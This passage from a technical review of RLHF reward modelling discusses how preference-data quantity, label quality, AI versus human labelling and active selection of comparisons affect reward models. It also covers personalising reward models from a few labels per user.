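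The theories differ on how much a label reveals about responses that labellers did not compare. With fixed features, a few thousand well-chosen comparisons could determine all the weights, and the reward model could then score any response, so the number of comparisons would soon stop limiting the policy. In the selection model, each label gives information only about the responses that labellers compared, so the limit keeps rising with M. Real reward models probably fall between the two. They generalise to new responses, as the fixed-feature theory assumes, but their choices were still improving at 300,000 comparisons.

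## Results from very large datasets, and the effect of diversity and label quality

More preference data can keep improving reward models far beyond the tens of thousands of comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic studied. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team trained reward models on about 15 million pairs, and Skywork AI trained some on 26 million. Both teams saw improvement only in some abilities, and Skywork saw it only after people and models had checked the labels.

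### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took their pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. For each question, they picked two answers with different vote totals and treated the one with more votes as preferred. An answer the questioner had accepted got one extra vote.

They trained Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes on this data for one pass and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources. Three test whether a reward model rejects answers that read well but are off topic, incomplete or factually wrong. Six have verifiably correct answers in subjects such as maths and programming. The last three record the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained labellers and GPT-4.

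| What the test measures | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flawed answers | Loss kept falling | Loss kept falling | Loss kept falling |
| Recognising correct answers | No improvement on any test | Slight improvement on two tests, worse results on some harder ones | Loss kept falling |
| Predicting preferences | No improvement with more data | No improvement with more data | No improvement with more data |

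Where the loss kept falling, it roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by a similar proportion. The 72-billion-parameter model learned about correctness from forum votes, but a team that tried only the smallest model would have concluded that reward models learn nothing about correctness from them.

Late in training, after about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's training loss suddenly dropped. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences, but the drop happened in a single run, so it could also be a quirk of that run.

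### Why the preference curves stayed flat

Reward models can learn people's preferences better with more data, despite the flat results on preference tests. Those tests required models trained on StackExchange votes to predict the choices of other people, or of GPT-4. On held-out StackExchange votes, the models' accuracy kept rising with more data.

Length explains some of the mismatch. Very early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the StackExchange pairs in which users preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model was learning to stop treating length as a sign of quality, which can lower its score on a test whose judges like long answers.

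To correct for this, the team added the differences in length and formatting to the reward model's prediction, with weights fitted to each test set. After the correction, the largest model predicted people's preferences better than the 7-billion-parameter model. But more training data still brought no improvement, and the correction hardly changed the results on the trained labellers' ratings. Wang and colleagues suspect that what forum users value conflicts with what the test judges value in other ways, but they did not identify how.

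Best-of-N gave similar results. The team had the reward models choose from 256 responses to each prompt and scored the winners on two benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. On Arena Hard, results improved until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, the largest reward model did best after only 600,000, so the number of useful pairs differed by a factor of about 17 between two tests of the same reward model. The Arena Hard judge is told to value concise answers, while the Alpaca Eval judge is just asked which answer people would think is best.

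Reward models seem to predict people's preferences better when trained on more labels from the same group of people. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two public collections of Chatbot Arena votes and tested them on other votes from the same site. The model trained on about 55,000 votes was 67.1% accurate, and the one trained on about 100,000 was 69.4% accurate. That is a larger gain per doubling than OpenAI found for summaries, although the two collections may differ in more than size. The model trained on more votes had a slightly lower average score across seven benchmarks, 61.7 against 62.5, but most of those benchmarks test something other than preferences.

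### Forty million public pairs

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public datasets. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models, and models also generated many of the labels.

A reward model first trained on about 80,000 pairs did not improve when 12 million unchecked pairs from an early version of this collection were added to its training data. Combining all the popular public datasets didn't help either. Training on the combination gave an average of 68.9 on the seven benchmarks, while training on the best single dataset gave 69.4.

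The outcome was very different once they had checked the labels, which they did in two stages:

1. People verified a small part of the data, using search engines and language models to check facts and code. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with some of the human-verified examples in their prompts. The team repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.
2. A reward model trained on those labels checked the remaining tens of millions. If it agreed with a pair's original label, the pair could stay, and if not, language models decided. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, provided another check.

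This left 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The team's previous reward model started from the same Llama model and was released with a dataset of 80,000 pairs, so comparing the two reward models gives a rough idea of the gain from each doubling of the data. There are also results on six of the benchmarks from partway through an earlier training run, when the model overtook the best open model after only 290,000 checked pairs.

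| Training pairs | Average on six benchmarks | Average gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 68.7 | |
| 290,000 | At least 73.3 | At least 2.5 points |
| 26 million | 86.1 | At most 2.0 points |

Accuracy therefore seems to have kept rising by about two points per doubling into the millions. Each additional pair added far less accuracy by the end, but the gain per doubling had shrunk only slightly. However, Liu and colleagues also improved the labels as they added more, so quantity alone can't explain the gain.

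The starting model also mattered a great deal. With the same 26 million pairs, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3, 6.5 points less than the Llama model of the same size. Within the Qwen family, going from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters added 8.4 points.

Better reward models led to better policies in both projects. Liu and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter policy that averaged 33.2 on four tests after instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning with their old 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while the new one raised it to 40.9. At Alibaba, training the reward model on forum votes before the company's own preference data raised the resulting policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on an internal programming test and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing. All these scores come from automatic tests, and neither experiment varied only the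 number of labels.

### Small datasets on the same tests

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset relies on careful human ratings and is tiny by comparison. It has 10,679 prompts, each with two responses, on about 1,000 topics, according to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025). *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a helpfulness scale from 0, for a response that misses the point completely, to 4, for one that fully matches what the user wanted. Responses also get four other ratings, including correctness and verbosity. The helpfulness ratings alone yield about 7,000 comparisons, presumably because many pairs of responses got the same rating.

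Published scores for reward models trained on this data can be misleading because they depend heavily on the benchmark and the starting model. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, released with a follow-up dataset in October 2024, scores 93.9 on the original RewardBench. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from July 2025 scores 96.4, 2.5 points more. But on a harder benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, Nvidia's model scores 63.2 and Skywork's scores 83.4.

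Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training reward models on about 40 public datasets with the same method. The model trained on HelpSteer2 averaged 63.6 on the seven benchmarks. The model trained on its 2025 successor, HelpSteer3, averaged 68.2, nearly matching the 68.7 from training on about 700,000 pairs collected from other sources.

Wang and colleagues also compared datasets on equal terms. They trained the same two Qwen models on 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, 100,000 from UltraFeedback and 800,000 from a collection called RLHFlow. They did this both with and without first training on the forum votes. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes, corrected for length and formatting:

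| Comparisons | 7 billion parameters | 7 billion, after forum votes | 72 billion parameters | 72 billion, after forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The 7,000 comparisons from trained labellers were about as useful here as 100,000 from UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a language model. The largest dataset still gave the best results in every column.

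The table also shows that a better starting model can make up for having fewer labels. The 72-billion-parameter model that had learned from forum votes reached 66.7% with 7,000 comparisons, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter model reached with 800,000. The larger model still relied on human judgement, since forum users cast millions of votes, but nobody had to pay for them.

Small datasets were less competitive on questions with a correct answer. On five tests of such questions, the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 65.5% with HelpSteer2, 68.0% with UltraFeedback and 73.5% with RLHFlow. Training the model on forum votes before HelpSteer2 raised its average to 70.8%, closing about two thirds of the gap with RLHFlow.

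### Distinct prompts and varied topics

In Hou and colleagues' maths experiment, a given number of labels worked better when spread over more questions, with fewer solutions to each. Whether the questions also need to cover many subjects is a separate issue.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on different sections of StackExchange. Each pair in their data came from a separate question, so the sections differed mainly in subject. The average over five benchmarks hardly changed:

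| Training questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of StackExchange | 71.7 |
| Mathematics only | 71.6 |
| Programming only | 71.9 |
| Programming, with more questions on rare topics | 71.8 |
| Everything except mathematics and programming | 71.8 |

A reward model trained only on maths answers judged general conversation as well as one trained on every subject. Wang and colleagues conclude that users of the same forum judge answers in much the same way whatever the topic.

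The source of the labels mattered much more. With 800,000 pairs from each site, the average was 71.7 for StackExchange, 62.8 for Quora and 62.3 for Reddit. The researchers attribute StackExchange's higher average to its stricter moderation.

A narrow dataset may not always be enough. Variety probably matters more when the standard labellers judge by changes, as it did between Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons, than when only the subject changes.

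### Contrast between the two responses

Many pairs in public datasets are nothing like the varied, closely contested ones that should in theory be more useful. Skywork's labellers often found pairs in which the user had asked something vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. They discarded these pairs because there was no real preference to learn.

In forum data, the gap between two answers' vote totals roughly measures how clear the preference is. Wang and colleagues sorted their pairs by this gap and trained a separate reward model on each group. The average score over the five benchmarks was 70.3 for gaps of one or two votes, 71.3 for both three to five and six to ten, and 70.7 for eleven or more.

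The middle groups did best, as one might expect, though the differences are small. A gap of one vote could be chance, while a very large one may come from a pair that the model would get right anyway. The experiment tested how clear-cut the votes were, which is an imperfect measure of how much the answers differed. A popular question attracts more votes and so produces larger gaps, even between answers of similar quality, and two answers with almost the same number of votes may have nothing in common.

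### Wrong labels

The effect of bad labels depends on whether the mistakes are random. If a third of the labels are reversed at random, only a third of the signal is left, and the reward model needs about nine times as many labels. By that estimate, Skywork's 12 million unchecked pairs should have been as useful as about 1.3 million clean ones, more than 16 times the dataset the team started with, but they added nothing.

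Random errors therefore can't be the whole explanation. More likely, many labels shared mistakes that more data only reinforces, such as a preference for longer answers, or many pairs contained little useful information.

Filtering helped a poor source much more than a good one. Wang and colleagues scored the Quora and StackExchange pairs with an existing reward model and removed those where the scores contradicted the votes. The average for Quora rose from 62.8 to 72.2, even though the dataset had shrunk, while the average for StackExchange rose only from 71.7 to 72.5.

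They also trained reward models on the kind of pairs that the filter removed, and these models ranked most test pairs backwards. On RewardBench, a model trained on pairs with mild disagreement was right only 20.3% of the time. Reversing all of its choices would have given 79.7%, not far below the 84% to 86% for models trained on pairs that passed the filter.

The two teams interpret this kind of disagreement differently. Wang and colleagues think the rejected votes express real preferences and that filtering only teaches a new reward model to copy the old one, so they kept the votes when training on 15 million pairs. Liu and colleagues treated such labels as probable mistakes. They reversed the labels on pairs that their checks had rejected and added these pairs to the 26 million, and the average rose from 85.8 to 88.6. They acknowledge that they lacked the resources to verify the reversed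 pairs.

Selection could produce the backwards models even if the votes were sound. Suppose people had a good but different reason for each choice that the filter rejected. The filter still rated the preferred answer worse in all of those pairs, so a model trained on them would learn to prefer answers that look worse. The experiment therefore can't show whether the votes were wrong. Either way, the rejected pairs work against the rest of the data when a team is building a single reward model.

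Skywork's labellers had the same difficulty. When the team mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences, its reward models tended to learn irrelevant patterns such as text formatting. Liu and colleagues describe this as an early observation and give no figures for it.

### How far AI labels can replace people

Some preference pairs don't need a judge to label them. As Lambert explains, a developer can ask a model for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", then ask for the same poem without that rule. The first poem becomes the preferred response to the request that included the rule. In maths, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. These labels cost almost nothing, but they exist only for qualities that a program can check or a developer can build into the prompt.

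Liu and colleagues tested whether language models could check preference pairs in place of people. They began with a reward model trained on a small, filtered dataset, then added pairs checked by different methods. The average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points with people checking, but by only 0.1 points with language models alone, which could be chance. Showing the language models similar examples that people had already labelled recovered 0.9 points.

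The advantage of human labels depended heavily on the help that people had. In another experiment, the same labellers checked three similar sets of pairs under different conditions:

| What the labellers had | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | +0.4 |
| Notes from a language model on what a good response needs | +1.1 |
| The notes, a search engine and advanced language models | +3.2 |

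Results from the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking, so the gain from unaided human judgement may not be real. People were most useful when they worked with AI tools and made the final decision themselves.

The researchers also relabelled their human-verified pairs in several ways and counted how often the new labels matched the old ones:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Pairs with an objective answer | Subjective pairs |
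|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with the most similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Language models without guidance did worst on subjective pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The examples used for the last row came from the same collection as the test pairs, so its impressive figure partly measures how well the models copied this team's standards. It doesn't show that the models were closer to what most users want.

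Liu and colleagues say that fully automatic checking did not give satisfactory results, and that they couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models of the time on the whole dataset. Their labelling models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may need less guidance, particularly for maths, programming and factual questions, where the researchers already found language models with tools quicker than people and usually cheaper.

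Even in this project, people judged only a small share of the pairs. The team says that fewer than 500,000 pairs were fully verified. Fewer than 20 labellers worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. That rate suggests a total closer to 100,000 labels, or one for every 200 to 300 pairs in the final dataset. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a label from a language model guided by human examples, and $0.01 for an automatic check. At those prices, $50,000 would buy 50,000 human labels, 200,000 guided AI labels and 1.5 million automatic checks together. They suggest that a team could stop adding data when another million pairs raises the average benchmark score by less than about 0.3 points. If each doubling of the dataset adds two points, that happens at roughly 10 million pairs.

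## Choosing which comparisons to collect

A team can get more out of a fixed labelling budget by choosing which pairs of responses to have labelled. Most of the experiments described so far used pairs drawn roughly at random. In simulations, better-chosen pairs have cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to ten, and researchers at Google DeepMind project a factor of 1,000 at larger scales. None of the studies behind these figures collected new labels from people.

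### Why random comparisons lose value

A reward model learns little from a label it can already predict. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) measured how often this happens, using a reward model with 20 heads, small networks that each score responses separately. Each head picked the best of 20 responses to every prompt. In a typical batch, all the heads picked the same response for at least 10% of prompts, and the median prompt had about as much disagreement as a 17-to-3 vote. Labels on the unanimous prompts would rarely change which response the reward model ranks first.

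The heads also help separate two kinds of uncertainty. If every head gives response A a 50% chance of winning, the responses are probably evenly matched and another label will change little. If half the heads give A 90% and the other half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but a single vote for A is nine times as likely if the first group is right as if the second is. A reward model with one head would predict 50% in both cases.

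Random comparisons also become less useful as the policy changes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that a reward model can be inaccurate on responses that the starting model rarely writes. Suppose one style of answer makes up one in 1,000 of the starting model's responses but one in ten of the trained policy's. Of the 40,000 responses in 20,000 comparisons, about 40 would be in that style if the starting model wrote them, and about 4,000 if the trained policy did. On-policy sampling, which draws responses from the current policy, therefore keeps the labels relevant to what the policy now produces.

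### How the Google DeepMind algorithm works

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) combined on-policy sampling with a search for disagreement. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been instruction-tuned but not trained with RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts and collected one comparison for each prompt they used. To simulate the annotator, they used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They sampled its choices using Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its labels had some of the noise found in people's labels.

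The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of responses to a prompt, 100 reward heads each estimate the chance that one beats the other. The algorithm selects the pair on which these estimates vary most.
3. The simulated annotator labels the selected pairs, which gives 64 labels.
4. The algorithm updates the reward model's main score and then each of the 100 heads.
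5. It updates the policy using the reward model, first on the same prompts and then on 64 new prompts that need no labels.

Each head adds the output of a trainable network to that of a fixed random one. Heads trained on the same labels could otherwise make much the same predictions. The random networks help keep those predictions different where the labels don't yet determine the answer. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the model's parameter count.

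One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Before any training, the heads disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They disagreed most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral", for which a label would show which answer is better.

Updating the policy this often caused a problem. In earlier versions of the online algorithm, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy helped, but gave worse results than the solution the researchers settled on, which they call an affirmative nudge. The strength with which training makes a response more or less likely is

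P(this response beats the other) − 1/2 + ε

Here ε is a small positive number added to the strength of both responses. If the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of winning, the strengths are +0.2 and −0.2 without ε, and +0.21 and −0.19 with ε at 0.01. This may help because making a response less likely shifts probability to everything else the policy could write, including nonsense. Adding ε slightly favours text that the policy has produced.

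The team compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Choice of pair | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | Random | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest policy | Random | Retrained from scratch every 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | Random | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Greatest disagreement among heads | Every 64 labels |

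Each policy's win rate was the average probability, across 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated annotator would prefer its response to the starting model's. Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000.

The other two algorithms also did much better than offline RLHF, so some of the tenfold saving comes from using fresh responses rather than from choosing among them. Anthropic and Meta both updated their models while collecting labels. A developer who already does this should expect to save less than tenfold by switching to the new algorithm.

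### Whether the saving could reach 1,000-fold

Asghari and colleagues predict that their algorithm would do as well with a million labels as offline RLHF would with a billion. They get this figure by fitting a curve to each algorithm's win rate and extending both curves:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the value of n at which the curve gives a 50% win rate, and b controls how fast the win rate rises. The share of comparisons that the policy loses, 1 − w, falls by the same proportion with every doubling of n. If b is 0.1, each doubling removes about 7% of the remaining losses.

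Setting the two curves equal shows how the projected saving reaches 1,000-fold. If information-directed exploration gets k times as many labels, offline RLHF needs about k^c times as many to match it, where c is the ratio of the two values of b. Information-directed exploration goes from 20,000 labels to a million, a 50-fold increase, while offline RLHF goes from 200,000 to a billion, a 5,000-fold increase, so c must be about 2.2. The projection is very sensitive to c. Starting from the same tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold if c were 1.8 and about 3,500-fold if it were 2.5.

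The projection also extends far beyond the data. With 200,000 training prompts and one comparison per prompt, neither curve can have measurements beyond 200,000 labels. A million labels is five times that number, and a billion is 5,000 times.

The curve's shape is also a weakness, because it approaches a win rate of 100%, which would require an unlimited advantage in reward under the Bradley-Terry model. If the best achievable responses score 3 points higher than the starting model's, the win rate can't exceed about 95%, and both real curves would have to level off below the fitted ones as they approached that limit.

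Even a correct ratio could exaggerate the practical benefit, because the ratio is larger when the baseline gains less from additional data. Suppose offline RLHF gains half a percentage point of win rate each time its preference data doubles. A method that is just five points better would then count as saving about 1,000-fold on data, because offline RLHF would need ten doublings to match it.

The same simulated annotator supplied the training labels and judged the results. If it has a bias that people don't share, such as favouring long answers, a more efficient algorithm would learn that bias faster and its win rate would rise. The prompts came from an internal collection, and the researchers say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the work. The tenfold saving is therefore a strong result for one simulated setup, and the 1,000-fold figure is an untested forecast.

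Generating and scoring more responses takes computing time. Counting both sets of prompts, the algorithm generates 32 responses for every label, compared with about four for offline RLHF. However, it needs only a tenth of the labels to reach the same win rate. By a rough count, it can therefore match offline RLHF without generating more responses, since it generates about 640,000 for 20,000 labels, while offline RLHF generates about 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

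### Smaller savings against stronger baselines

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also reported a tenfold saving. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a small reward model, which picked the best of 100 responses. Their best method needed about 3,000 comparisons to perform as well as random selection did with 30,000.

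That method, double Thompson sampling, picks two reward heads at random and compares the response each scores highest. The labels therefore go mostly to responses that have some chance of being the best. Choosing the pair with the greatest disagreement, as the 2026 algorithm does, worked very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting labels on responses that earlier labels had already shown to be poor. This problem may matter less when the policy itself improves, because fewer of its candidates are poor. The 2026 comparison did not include Thompson sampling, so it can't show whether that is the case.

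Win rates eventually levelled off for every method in the 2024 experiment. The researchers attribute this to the reward model's limited capacity. Training it on only the latest 3,200 comparisons may also have contributed.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared their method, SEA, with a stronger baseline, a policy that trains online on random pairs of its own responses. SEA needed between a fifth and half as many labels to reach the same quality on Reddit summaries. It picks one response by Thompson sampling, then pairs it with the response for which the heads disagree most about which of the two is better.

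They also found that the best way to choose pairs depends on who provides the labels. Double Thompson sampling suits users of a live product, who have to read both responses, because it picks two that are likely to be good. With paid labellers, who can be shown a poor response if the comparison is informative, SEA's combination trained the best policy.

Not every selection method helps. APL needed far fewer labels than random selection with a policy of 1 billion parameters, but the advantage almost disappeared at 6.9 billion. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from a variant of APL on modern language models, whichever of several automatic judges provided the labels. It attributes this to the variety of responses that current policies produce and to how much the models learn in pretraining. No one has tested the variant on models with 70 billion parameters or more.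 Both methods select prompts with high uncertainty and then filter pairs of responses by the gap between their scores. Neither uses disagreement among reward heads, which may be why they did worse than SEA.

### Asking people only about the hard cases

A team can also let a model label the easy pairs and save human labels for the rest. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o label every pair in a dataset. They then trained a reward model on those labels and compared its scores with each label. They kept the labels that the scores strongly supported and automatically reversed those that the scores strongly contradicted. Humans labelled the pairs just short of the cut-off for reversal, and then the cycle began again.

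Human labels for 6% of Anthropic's comparisons (about 9,700 pairs) raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On OpenAI's Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the comparisons raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, policies trained with DPO on the resulting data also did slightly better than policies trained entirely on human labels. On Anthropic's data, they beat the instruction-tuned model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for policies trained entirely on human labels and 52.5% when the researchers randomly chose which pairs humans labelled.

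The way the team used the labels mattered as much as which pairs they chose. They repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out AI labels that looked doubtful. The table shows accuracy on Anthropic's comparisons with and without these two steps, starting from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini:

| Human labels so far | Accuracy with both steps | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
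| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,600 | 79.9% | 75.1% |
| 3,200 | 82.7% | 76.0% |
| 4,800 | 84.7% | 75.3% |
| 6,400 | 87.6% | 75.0% |
| 8,000 | 87.7% | 75.8% |

Without the extra steps, the human labels barely changed accuracy because thousands of AI labels outweighed them. With those steps, the first 1,600 human labels raised accuracy by 4.9 points, but the last 1,600 raised it by only 0.1, even though the method targeted the hardest pairs.

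Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from the existing datasets and edited them. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed those it disagreed with, which were 25% of Anthropic's labels and 20% of OpenAI's. The resulting labels are unusually easy for another reward model to predict, which helps explain how accuracy could approach 90% when Anthropic's own formula gives about 72% on helpfulness data.

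The researchers argue that the edits corrected more mistakes than they introduced, because policies trained on the edited labels did better. If so, a real labeller would still have been wrong on about a quarter of Anthropic's pairs. Averaging out that much random error takes roughly four times as many labels, so the 6% might become about 24%.

*AERO* applies the same division of labour while the policy is training. For each prompt, the 20 reward heads vote on the best response. If they disagree enough, the simulated annotator labels a pair; otherwise, the reward model provides a synthetic label, which is used to train only the policy. The algorithm sets the cut-off for each batch from the spread of disagreement in that batch.

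The table shows how often each trained policy beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, and how many labels from the annotator it used:

| Starting model | Random pairs, online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 8.8%, 64,000 labels | 11.5%, 45,300 labels | 11.7%, 27,300 labels |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 12.9%, 64,000 labels | 14.2%, 45,300 labels | 15.3%, 31,500 labels |
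| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.5%, 38,400 labels | 44.4%, 27,300 labels | 44.4%, 18,300 labels |

AERO used about half as many labels as random selection and scored higher. It needed about a third fewer labels than SEA, and its scores were close to SEA's except on the Qwen model. On Arena-Hard, a different benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter policies were hard to tell apart from each other or from the model they were trained from.

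To check that disagreement was a useful guide, Singhal and colleagues sent the annotator the same share of prompts, chosen at random. The policy did worse in all three repeats. But the automatic cut-off probably sent more prompts to the annotator than necessary. In a single run that sent only the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement, the policy did at least as well with 10,400 labels as AERO did with about 27,000.

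The synthetic labels matched the annotator's on 76.4% of 6,381 pairs. That is low given that the reward model labelled the pairs it was most confident about, on prompts where its heads mostly agreed, and that the annotator always gave the same answer to the same pair. Heads that share an encoder and learn from the same labels can make the same errors. If the errors were random, about 3.6 synthetic labels would provide as much signal as one from the annotator, but errors that the heads share would be harder to average out.

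AERO needs more computation than random pairing because it generates 20 responses to each prompt instead of two. Three runs with the 1-billion-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for random pairs, and saved 110,000 labels. That is about three extra seconds of GPU time per label saved, which is far cheaper than paying a person to compare two answers. The cost would be higher for larger policies, but so far it isn't a strong reason to choose pairs at random.

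### What would change with human labellers

People are less consistent than most of these annotators. When Liu, Chen and colleagues replaced their reward model with GPT-4o mini, whose choices were more variable, the results became noisier and APL did worse than random selection. AERO's filter is meant to limit this problem by leaving out pairs for which the heads typically give each response a nearly even chance of being preferred. It helped only slightly, but the annotator in the test was perfectly consistent, so there was little noise to remove. The filter might save more labels with human annotators, but it could also discard pairs on which groups of people firmly disagree.

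Informative comparisons may also take longer to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing comparisons only for how informative they are can produce questions that people find hard to answer. If a selected pair takes twice as long to judge as a random one, collecting a tenth as many labels takes a fifth of the working time, not counting the effect of any extra mistakes.

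Waiting for labels could be the biggest practical obstacle. Google DeepMind's algorithm updates both models after every 64 labels, so 20,000 labels require about 313 rounds. A simulated annotator answers almost immediately, but if people took an hour to return each batch, labelling would take about 13 days of round-the-clock work, and the training hardware would be idle for much of that time.

Larger batches would reduce the delays. Xu and colleagues found no significant benefit from splitting their labelling budget into very small batches, and they recommend two batches or a similarly coarse split. But they chose from a fixed set of responses, whereas an online policy keeps generating new ones. Periodic RLHF, with 25,600 labels per round, did much better than offline RLHF even with randomly chosen pairs. Selecting pairs by disagreement within rounds of that size would be much easier to run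 with human labellers, but Asghari and colleagues did not include this approach among the four algorithms they compared.

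## Personalising a reward model with few labels per person

No ordinary user will make tens of thousands of comparisons, or even the few hundred that a reward model trained only on their choices seems to need. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model trained only on one simulated user's choices needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. OpenAI's labellers spent about two minutes on each pair of summaries. At that rate, 500 comparisons would take nearly 17 hours.

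In 2023, Kirk and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how much data personalisation needs. They also pointed to the cold start problem, familiar from film and product recommendation, in which a new user has given no feedback and the system has nothing to adapt to. As possible remedies, they suggested that developers pool feedback from like-minded users, start from a known case that resembles the new user, choose questions carefully, or supplement human feedback with synthetic feedback. Users could also write down principles for the model to follow.

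Most later methods pool feedback without sorting people into groups. They use many people's labels to learn which qualities of a response people care about, and a few labels from each new user to learn how much that user cares about each quality.

### Shared features and personal weights

In these methods, the reward for user u is a weighted sum of features:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of feature scores for response y to prompt x, shared by all users, and w_u is user u's list of weights, one per feature. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, as in an ordinary reward model.

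Suppose there are ten features, including length and humour, and response A scores 1 point higher than response B on length, half a point higher on humour, and the same on the other eight. Priya's weights are −1.2 for length and 0.8 for humour, so her score gap is −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8, and she has a 31% chance of picking A. Daniel's weights are 1 for length and 0 for humour, so his gap is 1 and he has a 73% chance of picking A. A single reward model would have to make the same prediction for both of them.

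The ten features take far more data to learn than one person's weights. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts with an existing reward model that describes each response with 4,096 numbers. Turning those into ten features would take 40,960 shared weights, whereas each user adds only ten. In the theory of fixed features, ten labels per weight reduce the error to about 0.32. By that rule, learning one user's weights would take 100 labels, and learning the shared weights would take about 410,000, or 41 from each of 10,000 people.

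Experiments have worked with fewer labels per person. Shenfeld and colleagues learned the features for their method, PReF, from about 110,000 simulated labels in one experiment, and then used five or ten labels from each new user. So few labels can be enough partly because the methods constrain a new user's weights in advance. PReF penalises large weights, and LoRe allows only weights that are zero or positive and add up to one. Rough estimates of the weights are also good enough to rank pairs of responses whose scores are far apart.

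PReF learns the features and the weights in four steps:

1. Collect comparisons, recording who made each one, and arrange them in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses.
2. Find a small number of patterns that roughly reproduce the table, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. These provide starting values for the features and weights.
3. Train a language model to produce the features, adjusting them and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
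4. For a new user, freeze the features and fit only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution, so training can't get stuck at a worse one.

The table works only if several people judge the same pairs, and few public datasets have such overlap. Other methods need only a record of which labels came from the same person. Developers usually have this information when they collect the labels, but standard training doesn't use it.

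A personal reward model has to affect which responses the user sees, but training a separate policy for every user would take a lot of compute. Best-of-N avoids this by generating several responses from a shared policy and using the reward model to pick one. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), with up to 40 responses to each prompt. The model with personal weights, fitted to 30 labels, made better choices for simulated users than a single shared model did, and its advantage grew with the number of responses. Alternatively, a developer can train one policy per feature and blend those policies using each user's weights.

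### When a person cares about something the features omit

Suppose Priya also wants responses to name their sources, and none of the ten features measures this. If the longer response in her labelled pairs usually names its sources, she will keep picking it, and the reward model will learn to favour length. More labels of the same kind will reinforce this error. The model will then give high scores to long answers without sources, although she dislikes both the length and the lack of sources.

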